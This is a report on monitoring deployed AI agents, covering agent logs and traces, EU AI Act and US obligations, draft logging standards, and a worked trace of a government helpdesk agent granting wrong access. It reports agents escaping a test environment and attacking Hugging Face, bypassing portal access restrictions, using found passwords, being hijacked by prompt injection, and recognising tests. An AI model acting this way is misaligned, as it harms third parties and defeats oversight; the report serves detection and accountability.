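# Monitoring High-Stakes AI After Deployment: Agent Logs, Misuse Detection in Cybersecurity and Biology, and Controls in Government and Infrastructure

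## What monitoring after deployment is, and who can see what

Post-deployment monitoring means observing an AI system once people have begun to use it, to notice when it fails, when someone abuses it, or when it does things nobody asked for. Engineers have long monitored ordinary software this way, but AI systems are harder to monitor because the same request can produce different behaviour each time, and because many now take actions as well as answer questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any kind of measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation.

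The stakes are high when one wrong action can injure many people, cannot be undone, or decides someone's rights or livelihood. This includes the work of government agencies that decide on benefits and of companies or agencies that operate power grids and waterworks. It also includes general-purpose chat services, to the extent that a customer could use one to break into computers or work on a dangerous pathogen. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds financial services and AI safety research to the list and notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access.

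### An agent in an accounts office

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an AI system to compare last month's supplier invoices with the company's purchase orders and write to any supplier whose figures don't match. The clerk is the user, the employer that put the system to work is the deployer, and the company that built the underlying model is the developer. The system is an AI agent, meaning an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions in pursuit of a goal.

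The model itself only produces text. To get the invoices, it writes a request for a folder, the surrounding software fetches the folder, and the contents go back to the model as text. A request like this to an outside program, database or device is called a tool call. The invoice task might take forty tool calls, most of which only read something. A few, such as emailing a supplier, change something outside the agent, so they deserve more scrutiny than opening a file. Between calls, many models also write intermediate reasoning, which may or may not reach the deployer.

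Every system the agent touches can keep a log, a stored record of events with a time and a source for each. Suppose a clerk's request at 10:30 leads the agent to query a database at 10:39 and send a message at 10:42. The database and the mail server each log their own event, but neither entry shows that the two are connected or that the clerk's request set off both. A trace joins the log entries of one task, from the first instruction to the last effect.

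A monitor is whatever examines this activity and raises an alert. It can be a person, a fixed rule (such as holding any email to an address outside the supplier list) or a second AI model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a second model as now common. The second model may review the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm.

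Organisations choose how much of this to keep. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents run scientific computing jobs. The platform always collects usage figures, such as the length of tool calls and the number of messages per user, but it keeps the text of prompts and the contents of tool calls only for users who have opted in. From usage figures alone, the accounts manager would learn that the agent had been busy for twelve minutes, but not what it wrote to the suppliers.

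### Malfunction, misuse, and agents that exceed their instructions

If the invoice agent misreads a decimal point and accuses an honest supplier of overcharging, that is a malfunction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more conspicuous example, a misconfigured price-checking agent that overloads another company's service with requests. Malfunctions tend to show up as error messages, repeated calls, bursts of traffic, or output that disagrees with the source documents. Nobody is trying to hide them, but they can be hard to recognize because much real work has no checked answer to compare the output against, or gets one only weeks later.

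Misuse occurs when a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. If the clerk asks for convincing fake invoices and the agent produces them, comparing the agent's actions with its instructions will show nothing wrong. The evidence is in the request, and often only in a series of requests from one account over days. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone attacker who used both Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each company's logs would have recorded only the part of the operation that used its own model.

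Now suppose the clerk's request is proper, but the orders database denies the agent access, and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it. The reconciliation may still be correct, in which case an error monitor would flag nothing. A monitor that checks prompts for bad intentions would also miss the problem, because the request was proper. To catch it, a monitor has to compare what the agent did with what the task allowed, so it needs the instructions and the tool calls together. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, calls such actions "uninstructed" and bases its formal definition of a control incident on that term.

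Hijacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. In an attack called prompt injection, a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions to forward the customer list to a stranger. To the clerk, this looks exactly like an agent exceeding its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA count it as an instructed action, because an attacker gave the instruction. An investigator can distinguish a hijacked agent from one that exceeded its instructions only if the trace includes the documents the agent read as well as the steps it took.

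### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test models before release, and Rao and colleagues call those tests valuable. But a test only samples an agent's behaviour, because the agent may act differently when given the same task again. If an agent completes the invoice task a hundred times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million runs. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real ones. They may not, because deployers connect models to tools and data the developer never saw, vendors add features, and users find purposes nobody planned for.

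Models can also tell tests from real use, at least when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five either-or questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need or to probe the model. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The study did not measure whether models change their behavior when they recognize a test.

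Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests without being asked to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers examined activity inside a Claude model and found signs consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of the problems in one standard coding benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. The model's own remarks are a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. From the first to the second, the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it raised the possibility unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

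It is less clear whether recognizing a test makes models behave better than they do in use. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it had spotted a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. This is a correlation, and the hazards that look most like a test may be the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* also reports that recognizing a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, so it poured the liquid.

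High-stakes settings make the problem worse because the task itself can reveal that it is a test. A model that is seldom used to run a power station has some reason to doubt that it is really running one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that if the model later meets the same tasks in real use, it will have the same doubts there, so the test remains a fair guide. That seems right if the test tasks match the real ones, but only records of real use can establish whether they do.

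The case for monitoring is that even useful tests are incomplete in ways that more testing won't fix. NIST (2026) supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security with a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent were weakening in successive frontier models, some faster than expected.

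### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST publication by Rao and colleagues, numbered NIST AI 800-4 and released in March 2026, is an attempt to find out what people who monitor AI systems do and where they get stuck. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) held three online workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also gathered 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The result is a list of six categories of monitoring:

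- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across the machines it runs on?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it, in the publication's phrase, "promote human flourishing"?

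No category covers only agents that exceed their instructions. The security category includes questions about models that scheme or subvert their monitoring alongside misuse by people, although the two problems require different evidence.

The main finding is that practitioners have no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools, a complaint that came up in both the workshops and the papers. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant remarked. Others did not know what to do about an anomaly, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring products. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also described logs scattered across many machines, the high cost of following long agent tasks, and little incentive to report incidents.

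NIST AI 800-4 records these views and sets no requirements. The quotations are anonymous and come from notes. How often a theme arose depends partly on who attended, so the counts don't measure how serious each problem is. The evidence also predates the agent incidents of 2026. These limits only slightly weaken the central finding, since people who had a trusted standard to work from would presumably have mentioned it.

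### Who can see what

Some of the points raised at the workshops follow from how agents are built. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cloud company hosts the environment where the agent runs, the developer controls the model, other firms run the tools, and the deployer supplies code and sensitive data. The table shows what each party can typically see when a deployer rents a model over the internet.

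| Party | Prompts | Reasoning | Tool calls | Real-world effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if it runs the model itself; through a cloud host, only where the terms allow | As for prompts | The request the model writes and any result sent back to it, but not the tool at work | Only if someone reports them |
| Deployer | Yes | Often only in part | Yes, if it records them | Mainly those in its own systems |
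| Cloud host | They cross its machines, but its rules may bar staff from reading them | As for prompts | Computing and network activity of agents it hosts | Little |
| Affected third party | No | No | Only requests that reach its own systems | Yes, those it suffers |
| Government | Not routinely | Not routinely | Public listings of tools; other records through legal process | Through reports and investigations |

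The developer's row varies most because what a developer can see depends on contracts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS, those developers have no access by default to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted that model had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now provides for storing all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks. For most OpenAI models, it provides for storing only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS also has a setting under which neither it nor the developer keeps anything. Two deployers on the same host can therefore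 leave very different evidence. If a deployer runs an openly released model on its own machines, the developer can't see any logs, prompts or outputs.

Deployers can see the most, but not everything. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that some developers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the deployer can see the agent's actions but can't read its reasoning. *AgentSpy* therefore records which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which outside machines it contacts, since this evidence doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Deployers can't see any of what employees do with AI through personal accounts, a problem that Rao and colleagues also heard about.

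The third party is in nearly the opposite position. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its own test. According to Chocron and colleagues, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible company, and the link became clear only when the two investigations converged. They propose planting a distinctive phrase in material the agent will read, then asking model companies to search a narrow window of their logs for it. This would fail wherever a customer had chosen to have nothing stored, because there would be no logs to search.

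Governments see the least, unless they deploy AI themselves. The traces of a company's agents are stored in that company's cloud accounts, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes them as hard to follow from outside unless something leaks. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop urge governments to collect data on how people use models and applications and to link it to records of incidents and harm. Governments could start more modestly by tracking the tools available to agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 agent tools from public repositories and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads of the server packages that supply them. A regulator could track the spread of payment tools in the same way, though download counts would not show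 which payments agents had made.

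## Finding out which rules and standards apply

The European Union's AI Act, the main binding law on monitoring AI systems, does not require anyone to keep logs of the invoice agent. If a similar agent sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, the Act will require continuing oversight and automatic logs stored for at least six months, though not before December 2027. What the Act requires, and from when, depends on what the system is used for, so anyone checking their obligations has to start there.

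The next step is to identify each company's role under the Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is often not the model's developer. If a control-software firm builds the chlorine agent on a rented model, that firm is the provider and the water company is the deployer. The model's developer has different duties, as the maker of a general-purpose model.

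### Which systems the EU rules cover

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, deciding on public benefits, and acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI is high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under one of these laws.

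The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Many older guides to the Act still show the original dates.

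The same amendment narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance, such as an agent that schedules pumps to save electricity, doesn't meet the first test. The agent would probably still qualify under the second if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water.

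If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new rules apply, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

### What the logs must make possible

Article 12 is short. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

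- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- supporting the provider's monitoring after sale
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation

The article lists fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The chlorine agent's provider has no such list and must work out which events to record.

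Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Under both articles, each company only has to keep logs that it controls, so if the water company runs the agent entirely on its own machines, the provider may have no logs to keep.

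Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have, according to the text of the Act republished by Springlex.

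### A disputed date for monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires a provider that has sold a system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still complies (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*). Some of that data may come from deployers. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a template for the plan by February 2026, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a voluntary template.

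It isn't clear when Article 72 starts to apply. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks regulation, monitoring after sale became compulsory on 2 August 2026 for makers of most Annex I products. That follows from a literal reading of the dates.

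Under this reading, a provider would have to check a system that the law doesn't yet classify against requirements that don't yet apply. The postponed part includes both Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, and the requirements against which Article 72 expects the provider to judge its system. The grace period for older systems also makes little sense if their providers already have monitoring duties. The later date therefore seems the better reading, but providers shouldn't rely heavily on it. The monitoring plan takes time to build, and a provider that starts early will have data from before the deadline for comparison.

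Enforcement may also lag behind the dates. National market surveillance authorities received their powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026). Where one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises instead, and it can order the company to keep data needed for an investigation. Critical infrastructure is an exception, so a national authority would supervise the chlorine agent regardless of who built it.

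### How the duties on the largest models differ

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev (2026), a guide to the Act's timetable, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The amendment did not postpone them. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the model against theft and attack, and to track and report serious incidents.

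These duties apply to the model regardless of what customers use it for. They include no equivalent of Article 12 and set no minimum period for keeping logs. A developer needs some view of how people use its model to track serious incidents, but Article 55 doesn't specify a method. The accompanying voluntary code of practice does include monitoring after release. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies.

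### Two logging standards, neither finished

Article 12 leaves providers to choose which events to log, and technical standards are supposed to help them choose. The standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow a European standard once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, because authorities must then presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

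Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains their division of labour, which is based on a 1991 agreement between the international standards body ISO and its European counterpart CEN. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical groundwork for logging any AI system. The European standard, EN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the articles of the AI Act.

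ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out three kinds of trigger for a log entry. These are ordinary operation, including user requests, software errors and suspected attacks; automated monitoring, such as a check that detects drift in a model's performance; and human oversight, such as an operator overriding a decision. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify the choice in its technical documentation. The provider must also specify what happens if the log runs out of memory, which for the chlorine agent means deciding in advance whether dosing stops or continues unrecorded.

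The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, bases the depth of logging on the possible harm. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. For example, six months might be far too short if contaminated water causes an illness that appears years later. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

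Neither document is ready to rely on. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard 2026 but still lists its European adoption as unfinished. That adoption is forecast for June 2027. EN 18229-1 went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, which would give providers six months before the first deadline, minus the time the EU takes to cite the standard.

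### Guidance and state law in the United States

The equivalent American work is voluntary. In early 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards for agents, covering security, identity and ways for agents from different companies to work together. It also issued a request for information on securing agents, including monitoring, logging and incident response, and took comments until 9 March. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects this work to influence government purchasing and bank supervision, though it is not binding. That is plausible because companies already widely use NIST's earlier risk framework.

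NIST has since published useful but piecemeal material, none of which is a logging standard. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) are NIST blog posts on agent identity, which covers how a system identifies which agent is acting and what it may do. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA released incident practices that include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors and retaining evidence. These are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft released in November, classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December 2026.

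The documents are harder to find because their vocabulary has changed. The NIST centre behind the initiative, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The October practices and the November draft accordingly use "SI" where older documents used "AI". The "SI agents" in the October practices are the same kind of system as the invoice agent.

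Some states do have binding rules. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most advanced models to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report those incidents to the state. These include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could hardly notice this without monitoring, but the law doesn't prescribe any logs or methods. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

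Federal law could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for national legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the order didn't invalidate either law. An act of Congress or a court ruling could, and developers should check for either before planning around the dates in the state laws. Federal agencies follow separate rules for the AI they use.

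| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Developer or provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Build in automatic logging; keep logs at least six months | No duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from the same dates | No duty | Monitor use; keep logs at least six months; suspend use and warn if a risk appears |
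| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, start date disputed | Monitor the system throughout its life under a written plan | May have to supply data |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since 2 August 2025 | For models with systemic risk: evaluate, secure, track and report serious incidents | No duty |
| ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18229-1 | Not yet adopted in Europe; voluntary afterwards | A way to show compliance with Article 12 | Useful when buying a system |
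| October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Monitor, secure the monitors, keep evidence | The same, where relevant |
| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026, unless federal law displaces it | Largest developers: publish a framework; report critical incidents | No duty |

### Whether rules written for fixed systems fit agents

The AI Act grew out of product safety law, in which a company designs a product for a purpose, has it assessed and sells it. An agent can take different steps toward the same goal each time and gain new tools after it is sold, so the same rules may not work for both agents and ordinary products.

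Judged by wording alone, these logging rules and draft standards fit agents better than one might expect. Article 12 lists the purposes of logs but not the fields they must contain, so nothing in its wording depends on a system behaving the same way twice. The possible log sources listed in the ISO/IEC draft include communication with users, communication between the system and its components, and the use of outside data. For an agent, these correspond roughly to prompts, tool calls and the documents it reads. Under CEN's draft, an event can also be an expected change that doesn't happen, which would cover an approval that nobody gave before the agent opened a valve.

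CEN's definition of traceability is less suited to agents. It requires logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose an operator tells the chlorine agent to leave one reservoir alone, but it finds an engineer's password and adjusts that reservoir anyway. The agent is still the version sold, and adjusting chlorine is its intended purpose, so the logs could meet CEN's definition without including the instruction the agent breached. A provider could argue that Article 12's first purpose, spotting risky situations, already covers this case, but it would be safer to record the limits of each task explicitly.

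A bigger problem is that the rules leave out some systems that could do serious damage. A coding agent with administrator access to a company's servers isn't high-risk under Annex III unless someone uses it for a listed purpose. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for authorising assessment bodies, under "other emerging AI technologies", and that mention adds no logging duty.

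It is also unclear who should join the logs together. Each company is required to keep only the logs it controls, but an agent's trace may run through the systems of four or five companies. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring a provider to have written agreements with its suppliers of tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaching this requirement. But the article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, and agents use many of those.

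Frequent updates also make the rules harder to apply. The grace period for older systems depends on an unchanged design, which a provider that swaps in a new model every few months would struggle to claim. After the grace period, a change counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. Providers can plan for some changes in advance, but a deployer that connects the agent to a new tool may not realise that this could be a substantial modification.

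Standards have so far struggled to keep pace. The EU postponed its law partly because the standards weren't ready. According to DIN, its project on ISO/IEC 24970 began in October 2024, so European publication in June 2027 would come more than two and a half years later. American guidance moves faster, but it is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of their guidance.

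The standards' drafters have partly anticipated the problem. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, people "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The draft therefore mostly describes how to choose events, and a method goes out of date more slowly than a list. However, two providers of near-identical chlorine agents could both follow the standard and keep quite different records, so an investigator could reconstruct an accident at one waterworks but not at the other. A short set of compulsory logging requirements for agents, like the one Article 12 already sets for biometric systems, would reduce that risk without fixing everything else that providers log.

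## Recording what an agent does

Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 24970 gives deployers a list of fields that an agent's log must hold. A practical test is whether someone who wasn't there, such as an auditor or a judge, could reconstruct the task from the log alone. Running the task again is a poor substitute, because the model may take different steps the second time and the files it used may have changed. To pass the test, a log needs roughly these fields:

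| Field | What to record | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The person or system that set the task, and when | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Agent and model | The agent's own identifier, its owner and the exact model version | Did an update cause the fault, and which other tasks ran on that version? |
| Instructions | The request and the deployer's standing instructions, word for word | Did the agent exceed its instructions or follow bad ones? |
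| Permissions in force | What the agent could do at that moment, and the rule that allowed each action | Did the agent get around a limit, or was there no limit? |
| Material read | Documents, web pages and messages from other agents | Did something the agent read change its course? |
| Tool calls | The tool, the arguments (the details sent with the request) and the result | What did the agent try to do, and what came back? |
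| Approvals | Who approved, when, and the exact text they saw | Did the person approve this action or a different one? |
| Sub-agents | Each agent that the first one created, with its instructions and permissions | Who set the sub-agent to work, and within what limits? |
| Memory | Each saved note that the agent read, wrote or deleted, and the task it came from | Why did the agent act on something that appears nowhere in this task? |
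| Errors and refusals | Failed calls, denied requests and retries | Did the agent hit a barrier and look for another way through? |
| Effects | The affected system's own record of what changed | Did the action happen, and what did it change? |

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, argues that the evidence of an agent's action should include the permissions in force at the time and the version of the policy that allowed it. Organisations may leave out the permissions because they think they already know them, but permissions change, and a policy document only describes what the agent should have been able to do. Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, also wants separate policy software to decide whether the agent may act and to record that decision. Otherwise the only explanation of why the agent could act would come from the agent itself.

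Failed calls may be the first sign that an agent is working around a limit. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines in June 2026. It met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. Nobody notified the agency concerned, Services Australia, for twelve weeks. A log of only successful calls would show the agent opening the files but not the earlier refusals.

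What an agent reads matters most when agents influence each other. After the attack on Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated what the OpenAI agents had done. According to Goli, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. To work out why a particular agent joined, an investigator would need to know which messages it had read beforehand.

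Goli would ask for less of this from an agent that summarises public documents than from one that can move money, change records or write to outsiders.

### How entries become a trace

The software that starts a task gives it a random identifier, the trace ID. Each step then gets its own ID and also records the ID of its parent, the step that set it off. When an agent runs several steps at once, the parent IDs are the only reliable way to tell which step caused which, because timestamps show only the order of events.

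A trace continues outside the agent's own software only if that software sends the IDs with each tool call and the tool copies them into its own log. Trace Context, a web standard from 2020, defines a header for sending the IDs. If a tool ignores the header, the investigator has to match log entries by time and account name, which is unreliable on a busy system.

Sometimes the cause of an agent's action lies in an earlier task. For example, the agent might act on a note it saved weeks ago while working for someone else. The two tasks have separate traces, so the entry for reading the note should include the ID of the trace in which the agent wrote it.

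OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tools many companies use to trace ordinary software, has extended its conventions to AI agents. The conventions give standard names to operations such as creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool. They also name fields for the agent's ID, the model requested, the model that responded, and the arguments and result of a tool call. These shared names let one program read the records of agents from several vendors.

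At the start of 2026 the project still labelled its AI conventions "Development", so names and definitions could change, and anyone using them should record the version they followed. The most revealing fields, which are prompts, outputs and the arguments and results of tool calls, are optional and off by default, partly because they can hold sensitive data. A deployer could therefore follow the conventions and still have a log that shows only that an agent called a payments tool and waited two seconds. Permissions and human approvals had no standard fields, so deployers had to invent their own.

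### Who is acting for whom

A trace shows which step caused another, but it doesn't prove that anyone had the authority to request that step. To prove that, each agent's credential has to carry the chain of delegation from the person who made the request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has had an extension for this since 2020. When the invoice agent contacts the mail server, its token (a digital pass) can name the accounts clerk as the person the agent represents and the agent as the current actor. If the agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the new token names the sub-agent as the current actor and still lists the first agent. The mail server can then log the whole chain.

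Under the extension, however, systems are meant to use the names of earlier agents in the chain only for information, not to decide whether to allow an action. The token's format also doesn't prevent a sub-agent from holding wider permissions than the agent that created it. Fisher points to a draft specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the context of the original authorisation along the chain and help ensure that each handover narrows the authorisation. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, NIST still regards chains of several agents as an open question.

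Engineers have begun to discuss a common approach to tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a "birds of a feather" session on the subject at its latest meeting in San Francisco. Engineers usually hold such sessions to see whether there is enough interest to form a working group, so a standard probably won't be finished soon.

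### A wrong permission at a government agency

Suppose Maria Ortiz, an analyst at an agency that pays housing benefit, asks the IT helpdesk for access to some reports. A helpdesk agent handles the request and creates a sub-agent, the directory agent, to make the change in the staff directory. Three weeks later Ortiz notices that she can edit claimants' bank details, and she reports it. In shortened form, the trace of her request has nine entries:

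| Entry | Parent | Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:02:10 | Ticket system | Ortiz writes: "Read access to the housing benefit reports until 30 June, please." |
| 2 | 1 | 09:02:12 | Helpdesk agent | Starts the task. Model version 3.2, standing instructions version 18. Permission: add staff to groups after a manager approves. |
| 3 | 2 | 09:02:15 | Helpdesk agent | Reads memory note 88: "For housing benefit reports, use group HB-Team." Origin of note: trace 3907, 14 January. |
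| 4 | 2 | 09:02:20 | Helpdesk agent | Asks Ortiz's manager, Daniel Reid: "Give M. Ortiz read access to the housing benefit reports until 30 June?" |
| 5 | 4 | 09:40:03 | Approval system | Reid approves. |
| 6 | 5 | 09:40:05 | Helpdesk agent | Creates the directory agent. Instruction: "Add M. Ortiz to HB-Team until 30 June." Permission: this one change, for ten minutes. |
| 7 | 6 | 09:40:08 | Directory agent | Calls the "add member" tool with Ortiz, HB-Team and 30 June. Access rule 12 allows the call because a manager approved the ticket. Result: success. |
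| 8 | 7 | 09:40:08 | Staff directory | Ortiz gains two rights: read housing benefit reports, and edit claimants' bank details. |
| 9 | 7 | 09:40:11 | Helpdesk agent | Tells Ortiz: "You can now read the housing benefit reports." Closes the ticket. |

The investigator starts with the harmful effect, entry 8, and follows the parent column backwards. Entry 7 shows that the directory agent made exactly the change it was instructed to make, so it was not at fault. The helpdesk agent sent that instruction in entry 6, and it specified the group HB-Team. Before that, the group appears only in entry 3, the memory note, and not in Ortiz's ticket or the question to Reid.

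The investigator then opens trace 3907, which records a similar request that the helpdesk agent handled for another employee in January. The agent looked up HB-Team, found that the group could only read reports, and saved the note. The note was correct at the time, but the directory's change history shows that on 2 February an administrator also gave HB-Team the right to edit bank details. The helpdesk agent relied on the outdated note without checking the group's current rights.

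Two safeguards also failed. Access rule 12 required a manager's approval on the ticket, but did not require the approval to match the change. Reid approved a sensible sentence without seeing the group's name or rights. The agency can now delete the note, require the agent to look up a group's rights before every grant, and show those rights to the approver. It can also search its other traces for note 88 to find anyone else who received the same access by mistake.

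Suppose the log had no memory field, so entry 3 was missing. The ticket is for read access, and the first mention of any group would be the instruction to use HB-Team. The agency would probably conclude that the model chose the wrong group. It might then switch models or rewrite the standing instructions, which would leave note 88 in place to cause the same error at the next request. It would also have no quick way to find the other employees affected.

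If the log includes the memory field but not the text of the approval request, suspicion falls on Reid. The log shows that he approved something and that the agent began adding Ortiz to HB-Team two seconds later, so he appears to have approved her right to edit bank details. He could say that he had agreed only to read access, but nothing in the log would support him. Access rule 12 would seem to have worked, and the agency would have little reason to fix it.

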